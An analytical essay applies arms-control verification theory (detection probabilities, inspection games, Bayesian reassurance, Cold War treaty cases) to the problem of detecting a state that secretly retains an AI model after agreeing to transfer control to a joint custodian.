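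*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that monitoring a site for longer can expose some hidden training runs but not others. The researchers simulated an inspector who reads a site's power meter in five-minute windows while the operator varies the work to conceal a training run. The operator could hide a large fraction of the individual windows, but evidence accumulated over a long run. Some difficult runs still triggered the detector several times as often as an innocent site would, so the test would eventually catch them. For 25 other runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not flag them however long the inspector watched. The test is also designed to detect training, while the holder of a retained model may only want to run it.

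### People who know

The remaining layers depend on people. Someone has to copy the weights, install the chips and pay for the electricity, and any of them might talk. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. He cites a US financial regulator's program as an example of how to reward informants. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a state that hides a model may punish anyone who reveals it.

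A larger project is more likely to leak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt under which states would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cheater might try to train a frontier model on many clusters just below that threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that this would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. It would also limit each unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes to make evasion even harder.

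Most of that network is unnecessary for a retained model, because its developers have already trained it. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would exceed the memory limit, but compressed to one byte per parameter, it would fit on 16 chips in a single room. Although those chips would support only a few agents, a small group of trusted engineers could maintain the hardware. Automated research would further reduce the number of potential informants, so whistleblower programs might become weaker as retained models became more dangerous.

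Intelligence agencies can look for a project whose staff stay silent. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the most capable cyber-espionage organizations have more than 1,000 personnel and can run operations for years. That is a reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but they may be too slow if decisive use is only 12 months away. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheaper but also produce much more disinformation and fabrication. Human sources would therefore become more valuable, but agencies usually need a long time to recruit them and test their reliability.

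Inspectors also rely on intelligence to decide where to go. DeSutter warned in 2004 that even a right to inspect suspect sites is useful only if inspectors know where to look and can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

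### Research on eight chips

Large-scale monitoring may still miss research on how to improve a retained model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that about half of recent algorithmic innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations the developers of each innovation had used and how powerful their hardware was, then assessed which innovations would have remained possible under various limits. Half would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to what it took to train GPT-2 (2019).

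Eight such chips fit in one server and draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

Eight chips are not enough to build a frontier model, and Barnett found that requirements doubled each year among the innovations that used significant resources. But a secret project could do its early work at a scale too small to detect and add chips only after it had found promising methods. By the time the other parties could detect it, the project might have used up much of the time they thought they had.

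### A model of discovery

Studies of covert AI projects usually discuss whether inspectors could find them, and seldom how long it would take. A simple model shows how much the time matters. Suppose that the other parties discover the project at a constant rate of *λ* per month. Let *T* be the time to decisive use and *R* the response time, both in months. As long as *T* is greater than *R*, the chance that they find the project in time is

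1 − *e*<sup>−*λ*(*T* − *R*)</sup>.

If the detection rate is 5 percent a month, decisive use comes after 12 months, and a response takes three months, they have nine months to find the project and about a 36 percent chance of doing so. If decisive use comes after 36 months, they have 33 months and about an 81 percent chance. To reach 90 percent in the 12-month case, they would need a detection rate of about 26 percent a month.

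| Discovery rate per month | Decisive use after 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months | After 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 16% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 14% | 36% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 59% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 26% | 54% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

*(Chance of discovery in time, with a three-month response)*

None of these rates comes from data on AI projects, and Cold War cases are only a loose comparison. The United States learned of both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-23 transfers about four years after they began. If discovery took four years on average, the rate would be about 2 percent a month. The other parties would then usually fail to find and answer a retained model in time, even if decisive use took three years. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden much longer, though a secret AI project would need equipment that is easier to trace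 than bacteria.

The right-hand column shows why some forecasters are more hopeful. According to Astral Codex Ten, the *Plan A* team calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With that much time, even slow detection would probably succeed.

Much of this confidence depends on how much chips matter to AI progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that the process by which AI speeds up its own improvement would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing capacity, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If a leading lab could complete the process in one year, a secret project with a tenth of its chips would need about six years. The slowdown would be smaller if progress depends more on ideas than on experiments. The forecasters say members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects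 and that they remain substantially uncertain.

That uncertainty makes success less likely than the average time would suggest. Suppose decisive use is equally likely to take 6 months or 66. The average is 36 months, but at a discovery rate of 5 percent a month, the chance of finding the project in time is about 55 percent, compared with 81 percent if decisive use always took 36 months. The extra time in the slow case helps little because the other parties would probably have found the project anyway, while in the fast case they have only three months to find it.

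The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. A model on a drive in a safe gives off no signals, so months of hiding are weak evidence of how quickly inspectors would find it once someone began to use it. A project may be easiest to discover when its staff first divert the chips, and again when it expands. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, but they expect AI to give evaders steadily better tools. If AI monitoring also improves in bursts, the discovery rate could fall for years before it jumps.

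Some projects may have no realistic chance of discovery, like the 25 training runs that the power-meter test could not flag. Suppose inspectors find half of all secret projects at a rate of 10 percent a month and never find the other half. The average rate starts at 5 percent a month, but after 33 months they have found only 48 percent of the projects, compared with 81 percent in the simple model. Each month without a discovery is also less reassuring than the simple model implies, because more and more of the remaining projects are ones inspectors cannot find.

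### After detection, what?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, who later directed the US arms control agency, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "After Detection What?" As DeSutter recounts it, Iklé argued that whether a violator gains in the end depends on the consequences it faces, so detection alone is not enough. Other states tempted to cheat will also look at what happened to the last violator.

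DeSutter answered that every party to an agreement must respond to a violation. The consequences could be political, economic or, as a last resort, military. She added that American action alone would not be enough. This is a sensible aim, but it does not explain why states would act together when each could leave the response to others. Studies of AI verification often set this problem aside too. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis ends when inspectors detect a violation and does not specify what response would be enough to deter one.

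Response time includes the time needed to decide what happened. DeSutter says American officials check the exact wording of an obligation, look for independent sources and consider the other side's explanation, a process she calls time-consuming. Governments then have to choose a response and carry it out, and the response may take even longer to have any effect.

Past cases suggest that a three-month response would be fast. Almost seven years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the start of its demolition, and Russia never gave up the 9M729. The United States struck a Syrian air base within days of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, but the strike did not find or remove Syria's remaining chemicals. If the response to a retained model took nine months instead of three, the chance of success in the 12-month example would fall from 36 to 14 percent, and if it took a year,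 even immediate detection would be too late.

The other parties would probably first demand an explanation and access to the suspected site. The transferring party could refuse by saying that the site holds other secrets, or use the delay to move its drives. Treaty drafters could make this harder by treating a refusal as a violation in itself, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. The other parties would then not have to prove what was in the building before they acted, though they would still have to decide what to do.

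Other governments could impose economic sanctions, stop the sale of chips or cut the transferring party off from the custodian's models. These measures are less risky than force, and governments can increase the pressure gradually. But sanctions often take years to change a government's policy, and they work poorly if important trading partners refuse to join. Stopping chip sales could prevent a secret project from growing, but it would not affect the chips the project already has. A government that expected a decisive advantage within a year might accept the economic losses, especially if it thought its rivals would soon be too weak to maintain the sanctions.

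The custodian could also try to make the retained model less useful. It could run its own models on far more chips to find and repair weaknesses in its members' networks, or make the copy obsolete by developing better models. This would meet Nitze's requirement that a response deny the violator the benefit of the violation, and it would work even if nobody knew where the copy was. But both approaches take time, some weaknesses are easier to exploit than to repair, and a halt on AI development would rule out building better models.

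Sabotage could be faster. Rivals might break into the project's computers, corrupt its experiments or cut its power. But they would need to know a lot about the project, and a careful holder would keep its machines off outside networks. The target might also treat the attack as an act of war, or respond with its own attacks, perhaps using the retained model.

Military force could destroy a data center quickly once the other parties had found it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a hidden data center in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war. A threat to attack might therefore not be credible, and leaders who doubted that the model would become decisive would have good reason not to attack.

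None of these measures can reliably recover a retained model, because other copies may exist. A practical response would target the chips, which the holder cannot duplicate. Inspectors could count them, disconnect them and take them away, or place the site under permanent monitoring. The holder could do little with any remaining copies until it acquired more chips, so the other parties would have to keep looking for both copies and chips.

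Governments that wait for conclusive proof may act too late, but if they act on weak evidence, they may punish a state that has kept nothing, as happened with Iraq. The parties could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance on early steps that are automatic and easy to reverse. An unexplained power load might justify an immediate inspection and a suspension of chip deliveries, while force would require much stronger evidence. Governments could then respond faster without having to choose at once between doing nothing and going to war.

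Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against abuse when the same technology both detects and punishes violations, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This requirement would make it harder for one government to disable a rival's chips on a pretext, but it could also slow the response. In the hypothetical handover, the suspected state is a member of the joint custodian. If enforcement needed every member's consent, that state could block the response or keep asking for more evidence until the time to decisive use had run out.

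## How high must the chance of detection be?

Seismologists can calculate a network's chance of detecting an underground nuclear test of a given size, but not how high that chance should be. In SIPRI's study, Krass writes that a government that wants to be sure of detecting a secret test may ask for a 90 percent chance, while one that only wants to discourage a test may settle for 30 percent. Krass thought nobody could choose between these figures objectively, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and on the consequences of a successful or failed violation.

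The figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* lists two functions of verification, deterring cheating and building confidence between the parties. The same inspections can do one much better than the other. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives an example from the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. If inspectors check a random tenth of a fleet of satellites with an instrument that recognizes a warhead 90 percent of the time, each warhead has about a 9 percent chance of discovery. A state with five warheads in orbit would face a 37 percent chance of discovery, which might be enough to deter it. But inspectors who found nothing could claim only 43 percent assurance that there were no more than five, because even six would all escape notice more than half the time.

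### Deterring a cheat

A passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket faces a similar choice. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) studied ticket checks on Munich's public transport and found that dodging the fare stops saving money on average once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. For example, if the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, inspectors would need to check just over one trip in twenty.

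For a state, let *G* be the gain from a violation that succeeds and *L* the loss if the others catch it, both compared with complying. As before, *d* is the detection probability. A state that cheats can expect, on average,

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*.

It does better by complying if this amount is below zero, which means

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control, stated as the largest chance of escape that still deters.

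| Stakes for the cheater | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| The loss is three times the gain | 25% |
| The loss equals the gain | 50% |
| The gain is ten times the loss | 91% |
| The gain is ninety-nine times the loss | 99% |

By this formula, Krass's 30 percent chance of detection is enough if the loss from getting caught is at least 2.3 times the gain from success. That is plausible for a single nuclear test, because a state would learn something about a warhead but would not change the balance of power.

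A state caught cheating may lose the benefits of the agreement as well as face sanctions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state gives up more by abandoning an agreement if that agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. This is its reply to the common criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because each state would be too tempted to defect. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But a state that cheats secretly may hope to benefit from the others' restraint while gaining an advantage of its own. It loses the benefits of the agreement only if the others find out or if its own project causes the catastrophe.

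Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimate of *d*, which may be far from the true figure. Krass thought it useful to leave other states somewhat uncertain about what monitors can see. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that the United States was better at monitoring than the Soviets realized, and that they would worry more about cheating if they knew. A custodian could try to deter cheaters by publishing the results of tests in which its inspectors found hidden copies, but this might also show cheaters which hiding places the inspectors had missed.

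### When the prize is decisive

As the gain from cheating grows, the share of violations that inspectors can miss shrinks almost in proportion. They can miss 9 percent if the gain is ten times the loss from being caught, 1 percent if it is 99 times and 0.1 percent if it is 999 times. Threatening a heavier penalty would help, but other states can do only so much to a nuclear power without endangering themselves. If a state expected lasting dominance from a retained model, perhaps no credible penalty would come close to matching that gain.

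Inspectors would also struggle to show that their chance of detection had reached 99 percent. Even for known hiding methods, they would have to find about 300 test copies in a row to be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. To show a 90 percent chance of detection with the same confidence, they would have to find 29 in a row.

Punishment deters only if it comes before the violation succeeds. A state that has already gained an irreversible advantage keeps *G*, and it may be strong enough to avoid *L*. So *d* must be the chance that the others find the violation and stop it in time. If they would eventually find 90 percent of retained models but only a third of those soon enough, *d* is 30 percent. The threshold also holds only if the cheater expects them to act. If they have an 80 percent chance of finding a violation in time, but the cheater expects them to respond only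 half the time, the effective value of *d* is 40 percent.

However, the retained model may not bring the cheater decisive success. Suppose such success would be worth ninety-nine times the loss from being caught, but the state thinks an undetected model has only a 10 percent chance of achieving it. The expected gain is then 9.9 times the loss, and the threshold falls from 99 to 91 percent. If the chance of success is 1 percent, the threshold is about 50 percent. A custodian can therefore deter cheating with less inspection if it makes decisive success less likely, for instance by strengthening its members' defenses.

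Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development agreed by a leading country and a follower six months behind. In Gan's example, about a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret advance in time to respond is enough to deter it. In the formula above, this corresponds to a loss about twice the gain. But a country that made the attempt anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time, so Gan says reassurance requires a stricter bound.

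Gan also models the cost of deterrence. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating follower could catch up faster the later it started. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Monitors would therefore have to achieve the same chance of detection in less time, which costs more. In the example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than predict how long a real agreement would last.

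### Reassuring the other parties

The other parties care about how much suspicion remains after a search that finds nothing. The table applies the earlier formula, *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), to three levels of initial suspicion. Its last column shows the detection probability needed to reduce the remaining suspicion to 1 percent, a target chosen for illustration.

| Initial suspicion | Remaining if *d* is 50% | If *d* is 90% | If *d* is 99% | *d* needed to reach 1% |
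|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 81% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 99% |

If the custodian's members start with a 20 percent suspicion of cheating, finding nothing in a search with the 32 percent detection probability from Gan's example would lower it only to about 15 percent. The inspections might have deterred the transferring party, but the members would have learned very little from the search.

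The required chance of detection depends as much on the target level of confidence as on the initial suspicion. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as an example of what a verifier might consider sufficient. If the initial suspicion is 20 percent, a clean search would provide that confidence if it had a 56 percent chance of detection. For 99 percent confidence, the chance of detection would have to be 96 percent. How much confidence is enough depends on the harm a missed copy could do and on what the parties would face without a transfer.

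Deterrence and reassurance also affect each other. If the members believe that cheating isn't worth the risk, they have a reason to be less suspicious before the search begins. If their suspicion fell from 20 to 5 percent, the detection probability they need would fall from 96 to 81 percent. But a party that is not reassured may keep a copy of its own as insurance against the others. It is then harder to deter, because cheating offers it protection as well as advantage. If the prize is decisive, members are more tempted to cheat and more suspicious of each other.

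### False alarms

So far we have assumed that inspectors never accuse an innocent party, but real instruments and informants sometimes give false alarms. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 suspicious cases, of which 1 in 100 is a real violation. Their test detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent cases.

- Of the 100 real violations, the test flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 innocent cases, it flags 495.

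Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct. The test is still good at clearing suspects, since a case that raises no alarm has about a 0.05 percent chance of being a violation.

A second test can eliminate most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, 90 real violations and about 25 innocent cases will fail both tests, so almost four in five of the remaining accusations will be right. However, overall detection falls from 95 to 90 percent. The proposal for inspecting satellites uses this method, and its second test examines the gamma rays that a suspect object gives off. In a control transfer, the first test might look for an unexplained power load, and the second might be a visit to the building.

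O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects to rating verification only by its chance of detecting a violation. In 1979 Harold Brown told Americans that their intelligence agencies counted a 90 to 100 percent chance of detection as "high confidence" and a 10 to 50 percent chance as low. O'Neill points out that an inspector could score 100 percent by always declaring a violation. A proper description also needs the false-alarm rate, and should show how the two rates change together as the inspector demands stronger evidence before making an accusation.

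How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. From O'Neill's rule for deciding whether to accuse, it follows that a government should do so when the probability of a violation exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *F* is the cost of accusing an innocent party and *M* is the cost of letting a guilty one go. With a probability of 16 percent, an accusation makes sense only if a missed violation would be more than five times as costly as a false accusation. Someone who expects a retained model to be decisive would easily accept that ratio. This is a dangerous conclusion if the accusation leads to an attack, since five out of six targets would be innocent. A prompt inspection has a much smaller *F*, so weaker evidence can justify it.

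False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying is less attractive if innocent parties are sometimes punished. Suppose the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from cheating, the loss from a false accusation is half the loss from a true one, and an innocent party faces a 20 percent chance of a false accusation. Under Avenhaus's condition, the risk of false accusation raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 25 to 32.5 percent.

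### Weak links and shared failures

A custodian would have several sources of evidence and would need a way to combine their detection probabilities. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI computing into four subgoals. Inspectors must establish that declared work matched the operator's description, that it followed the rules, that declared chips did nothing undeclared, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the easiest, so the detection probability of the whole system is about equal to the lowest of the four.

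If inspectors would detect 95 percent of attempts to run a retained model on declared chips but only 40 percent of attempts to run one on hidden clusters, the overall chance of detection is about 40 percent, because a violator would use a hidden cluster. Raising the 95 percent to 99 would barely change that. Avenhaus reports a related finding from arms control, that inspectors should work hardest where violators have the most to gain, because violators will concentrate there.

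The rule has exceptions. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater could combine violations that might each be too small for its own check to catch, such as using some hidden chips and some spare capacity in declared data centers. They suggest leaving a margin by setting each threshold at, say, half the amount that would matter overall. The check least likely to catch a cheater may also be expensive to evade, in which case some cheaters will accept a higher risk of detection by another check.

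The six layers of monitoring, which include network taps and whistleblower programs, can back each other up, so the weakest-link rule does not apply to them. Each full layer covers all four subgoals, so if one layer misses a violation, another may catch it. As with repeated searches, this helps much less if the layers share the same blind spots.

Baker and colleagues identify several ways the layers could fail together. The technical layers all need secure hardware and software, which may come from suppliers the inspectors don't trust. If cheaters could train a model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, they would avoid both the security features in AI chips and the sensors attached to those chips. A state that used only a few vetted and closely watched people could weaken whistleblower programs, interviews and foreign espionage at the same time.

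The layers can also protect each other. Someone who wants to defeat a chip's security features may need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the chips or a factory to alter the design. Anyone involved could reveal the plan. A person in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design.

A retained model running on a small number of chips would escape more of the layers. Few people would need to know about it, and Baker and colleagues expect small workloads to fall within the error margins of power meters and similar sensors. On-chip features and network taps might still work, but only on chips that have them.

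### The same data, opposite conclusions

Even when the chance of detection is high, the parties may disagree about what the evidence means. Krass gives an example, which he credits to Meyer's *Verification and risk in arms control* (1984). A state moves an agreed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters. To show that it has no extra launchers, it opens some randomly chosen shelters to the other side's satellites. The other side counts the launchers and compares the count with what it expected. Someone who expects compliance and someone who expects cheating can each take the same count as confirmation.

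Suppose there are 1,000 shelters and the treaty allows 100 launchers, but some analysts suspect that there are 130. The state opens 100 shelters. The analysts should see about 10 launchers if the state is complying and 13 if it is cheating. They see 12, which is plausible in either case and only about 1.2 times as likely under cheating as under compliance. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who began with a 10 percent suspicion of cheating should raise it to about 12 percent, and one who began at 70 percent should raise it to about 73 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about as much as before.

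More shelters would eventually settle the question if both analysts kept updating honestly, but Krass doubted that suspicious governments would do so. In the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile deployment as a sign that one was imminent. Krass also warned against the opposite error. His example was Stalin, who ignored clear signs that Germany was preparing to invade because he was convinced that Hitler would keep their pact.

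Close monitoring can create suspicion. Krass describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. The researchers made both workers appear equally productive. When the students had to choose which worker needed more watching, almost all chose the one they had already watched closely, because they suspected that this worker had performed only when observed. Members of a joint custodian could likewise conclude that the transferring party behaves well only where they can see it. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* quotes a better aim from the strategist Thomas Schelling, which is to be as confident as the true state of affairs justifies.

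### What inspection games add

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may want to break a rule, in which each chooses its actions knowing that the other is doing the same. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to accounting and environmental monitoring. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the field as an extension of statistical testing. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the ideal inspection scheme induces the other side to obey the rules.

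Full compliance can depend on a binding promise to inspect. In Avenhaus's model, inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which the inspector wants to avoid. If everyone always complied, the inspector would do better to stop inspecting, but then someone would have a reason to cheat. Full compliance is therefore not stable, but it becomes stable if the inspector publicly and credibly commits to inspect, at a false-alarm rate high enough to deter cheating. For a control transfer, this is an argument for writing inspections into the agreement, so that the custodian's members cannot cancel them after a few uneventful years.

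Keeping the timing of an inspection secret also helps. Avenhaus considers a violation whose gain grows steadily until the inspector finds it, with a thorough inspection at the end of each year. If that is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. Adding one visible, error-free inspection halfway through the year cuts the necessary penalty to half a year's gain. If the inspector instead chooses the date at random and the other party can't tell when the inspection happens, the necessary penalty falls to about 37 percent of a year's gain. A custodian could get this benefit by examining power or network records without announcing when. But the calculation assumes that the gain grows steadily, and a retained model might bring its holder little until it suddenly became decisive.

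O'Neill found that better verification can leave the inspector less sure after an alarm. In one of his examples, a weak test catches 30 percent of violations and flags 20 percent of innocent parties. The other side cheats 53 percent of the time, so an alarm means a 63 percent chance of a violation. An improved test catches 76 percent of violations and flags 10 percent of innocent parties. Cheating falls to 12 percent, but an alarm now means only an even chance of a violation, because the inspector has good reason to doubt that the other side would cheat. This is evidence against the Reagan administration's view that good verification should produce few ambiguous findings. In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, because the inspector uses it to avoid false accusations and becomes more cautious about accusing the other side.

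Krass thought the simplifying assumptions in such models made them "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems, though he granted that they could describe some kinds of decision in an interesting way. He similarly thought that scenarios testing how much secret weapons would shift the military balance mostly left out politics.

Avenhaus is more hopeful but concedes part of the point. He offers the ticket model as practical advice and the general arms control model only as a source of insight. Even the ticket model did not fully fit. In theory, the fines should have paid for the inspectors, but Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors. He also warns that a small change in what the players know can completely change the best strategy, so experience with one inspection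 problem is a poor guide to the next.

The deterrence formula has the same weakness. Munich's transport authority knows its fares and fines, but nobody knows *G* or *L* for a retained model. Two governments could accept the derivation, yet one could demand a 25 percent chance of detection and the other 99 percent, because they disagree about what the model is worth.

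## Why do some demand near-certainty?

American critics of arms control who wanted near-certain verification seldom named a percentage. They argued about what would happen if the other side cheated and nobody noticed. Senator Jake Garn of Utah, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, opposed SALT II partly on these grounds. Garn (1979), in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, asked what good a treaty would be, even one that guaranteed American security, "unless you can prove that the Soviets will live up to it". He wanted inspectors who could "kick the tires", but expected the United States to rely mainly on satellites and listening posts. The country had just lost two important posts in Iran, which he said it could not replace before 1984, a year before the treaty would expire.

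### No time to recover

In the same speech, Garn rejected the idea that Americans would rise to the occasion as they had after Pearl Harbor. In 1941 they had months to build weapons and train troops, but Soviet missiles would arrive 18 to 22 minutes after the United States learned of their launch. He was arguing for a larger defense budget, but his point supports strict verification at least as well. A country that discovers a violation late can still catch up if the cheater's advantage grows slowly, but not if that advantage is already decisive.

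A government needs more reliable detection when the loss it fears is larger relative to the agreement's benefit. Let *B* be the benefit of an agreement compared with having none, and *M* the loss if a retained model goes undetected and becomes decisive. If every hidden model would succeed, the agreement is worth having only if the chance that one remains hidden is below *B*/*M*. A government that puts *M* at ten times *B* can tolerate a 10 percent chance. If it initially thinks a hidden model is 20 percent likely, it needs a detection probability of about 56 percent. If it puts *M* at a thousand times *B*, it can tolerate only a 0.1 percent chance and, with the same initial estimate, needs a detection probability of about 99.6 percent.

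Bryan Smith, who analyzed New START for the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2010, gave a related warning in a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) feared a sudden, legal build-up even more than secret cheating. New START counted the warheads loaded on missiles. American inspectors could check them ten times a year, which covered only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force, and they could not infer one missile's load from another's. Russia could also legally keep spare warheads and add them in a crisis, increasing its missile warheads by about a third, by one estimate. Smith preferred the original START treaty, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads based on what flight tests had shown it could carry.

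An AI agreement would face the same choice. If inspectors check only what declared chips are running today, the operator could load a retained model tomorrow. A stricter agreement would limit the total number of chips, whatever they are running, because any of them could run the retained model. This would leave less computing capacity for ordinary work.

In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) argued that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, especially for a country without strong missile defenses. This is consistent with Wiesner's curve, although Wiesner drew it to promote disarmament. DeSutter also warned that a government that overestimates its verification may neglect its other defenses, so a bad agreement can leave it worse off than no agreement. The members of a joint custodian could make this mistake if a search that found nothing persuaded them to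 stop strengthening their computer networks.

### Small violations and political will

Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming was more concerned about what democracies do after they detect a violation. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, recommended Wallop's article on the subject to the president, and a copy is in the White House's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) file.

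Wallop built on Iklé's question of what happens after detection, and explained why elected leaders would rather not find a violation. Unless the violator confesses, the public may not believe the evidence. Leaders who promoted the treaty would have to admit it had failed, then propose a more expensive and frightening policy. The time never seems right to accuse a partner in negotiations, and each ally can cite another's reluctance to justify its own silence. Wallop's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who later admitted he had kept quiet about German violations of the Treaty of Versailles for fear of losing an election.

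If this is right, a standard based on military significance has a serious flaw. It gives leaders a respectable reason to do nothing, because they can always call the latest violation insignificant. The violator learns that small breaches are safe and may try a larger one. A joint custodian could be especially prone to inaction, since each member might prefer that another make the accusation.

On the other side, a government that pursues every small suspected breach will often be wrong, and a false accusation does lasting harm. SIPRI compares this to Senator Joseph McCarthy's charges of communism, which hurt people even when they later cleared their names. But the Krasnoyarsk radar is good evidence for Wallop's side. The radar had little military significance of its own, yet the United States kept objecting for six years, until the Soviets agreed to tear it down. So a firm response to a small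 violation can succeed without military action.

### A party with a bad record

Smith calls Russia a "serial violator" of arms control agreements. By 2010 the State Department had accused Russia of violating START, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and two other treaties. The INF Treaty seemed to be an exception, but Russia was already preparing to break it with the 9M729 missile when the Senate approved New START that December. Smith thinks the Senate would have rejected New START if it had known this.

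DeSutter called it common sense to worry less about an agreement with Britain than about one with North Korea, Iran or Russia. Bayes' rule supports this view. In the earlier example, when the initial suspicion rose from 5 to 50 percent, the detection probability needed for reassurance rose from 81 to 99 percent.

It is harder to say how a state with a bad record could improve it. Smith concedes that Russia appeared to have complied with New START, but adds that nobody could really know, and that Russia may have been content with the build-up the treaty allowed. SIPRI describes a more extreme case, that of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. A study found no correlation between his public attitudes toward the Soviet Union and Soviet behavior. If good conduct never counts in a state's favor, the state has less reason to behave well. Henry Stimson made a similar point to President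 Truman in 1945, writing that the surest way to make a man untrustworthy is to distrust him and show it.

Smith could answer that good conduct does little to earn trust only because the inspections were weak. Inspectors who check 2 or 3 percent of a force each year cannot tell an honest state from a careful cheater, but thorough inspectors can. A distrusted state that wants a better reputation should therefore welcome thorough inspections. This is a good answer, provided the critics agree in advance to lower their suspicion if the inspectors find nothing.

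### Who goes first?

The 1946 dispute between Baruch and Gromyko was about which country should take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its atomic industry to international control while the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

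In 1947 the Soviets proposed a control commission with extensive powers of inspection, but still only after all nuclear weapons had been destroyed. In March 1955 the Western powers took the opposite position, proposing that no stage of disarmament begin until an international control body reported that it could enforce that stage effectively. Two months later the Soviets softened their position and offered to let international observers set up posts at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields during the first stage. The American delegate welcomed the change, but SIPRI recounts that the United States then broke off the talks and withdrew its earlier proposals.

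Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador at the nuclear test-ban talks of the late 1950s, compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass saw some merit in this. Once two states have committed to a goal, both have a reason to find the best available means of checking, even if it is imperfect. During SALT I, Henry Kissinger similarly concluded that the talks would advance only if the two sides first accepted the idea of a freeze and left its details for later.

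Krass also gave the American answer, that there is little point in shooting the bear if nobody can preserve the skin. He wrote that two governments could agree in principle to invent an anti-gravity machine and be no closer to having one. Governments can hide bad faith behind a vague promise just as well as behind an impossible demand for inspection.

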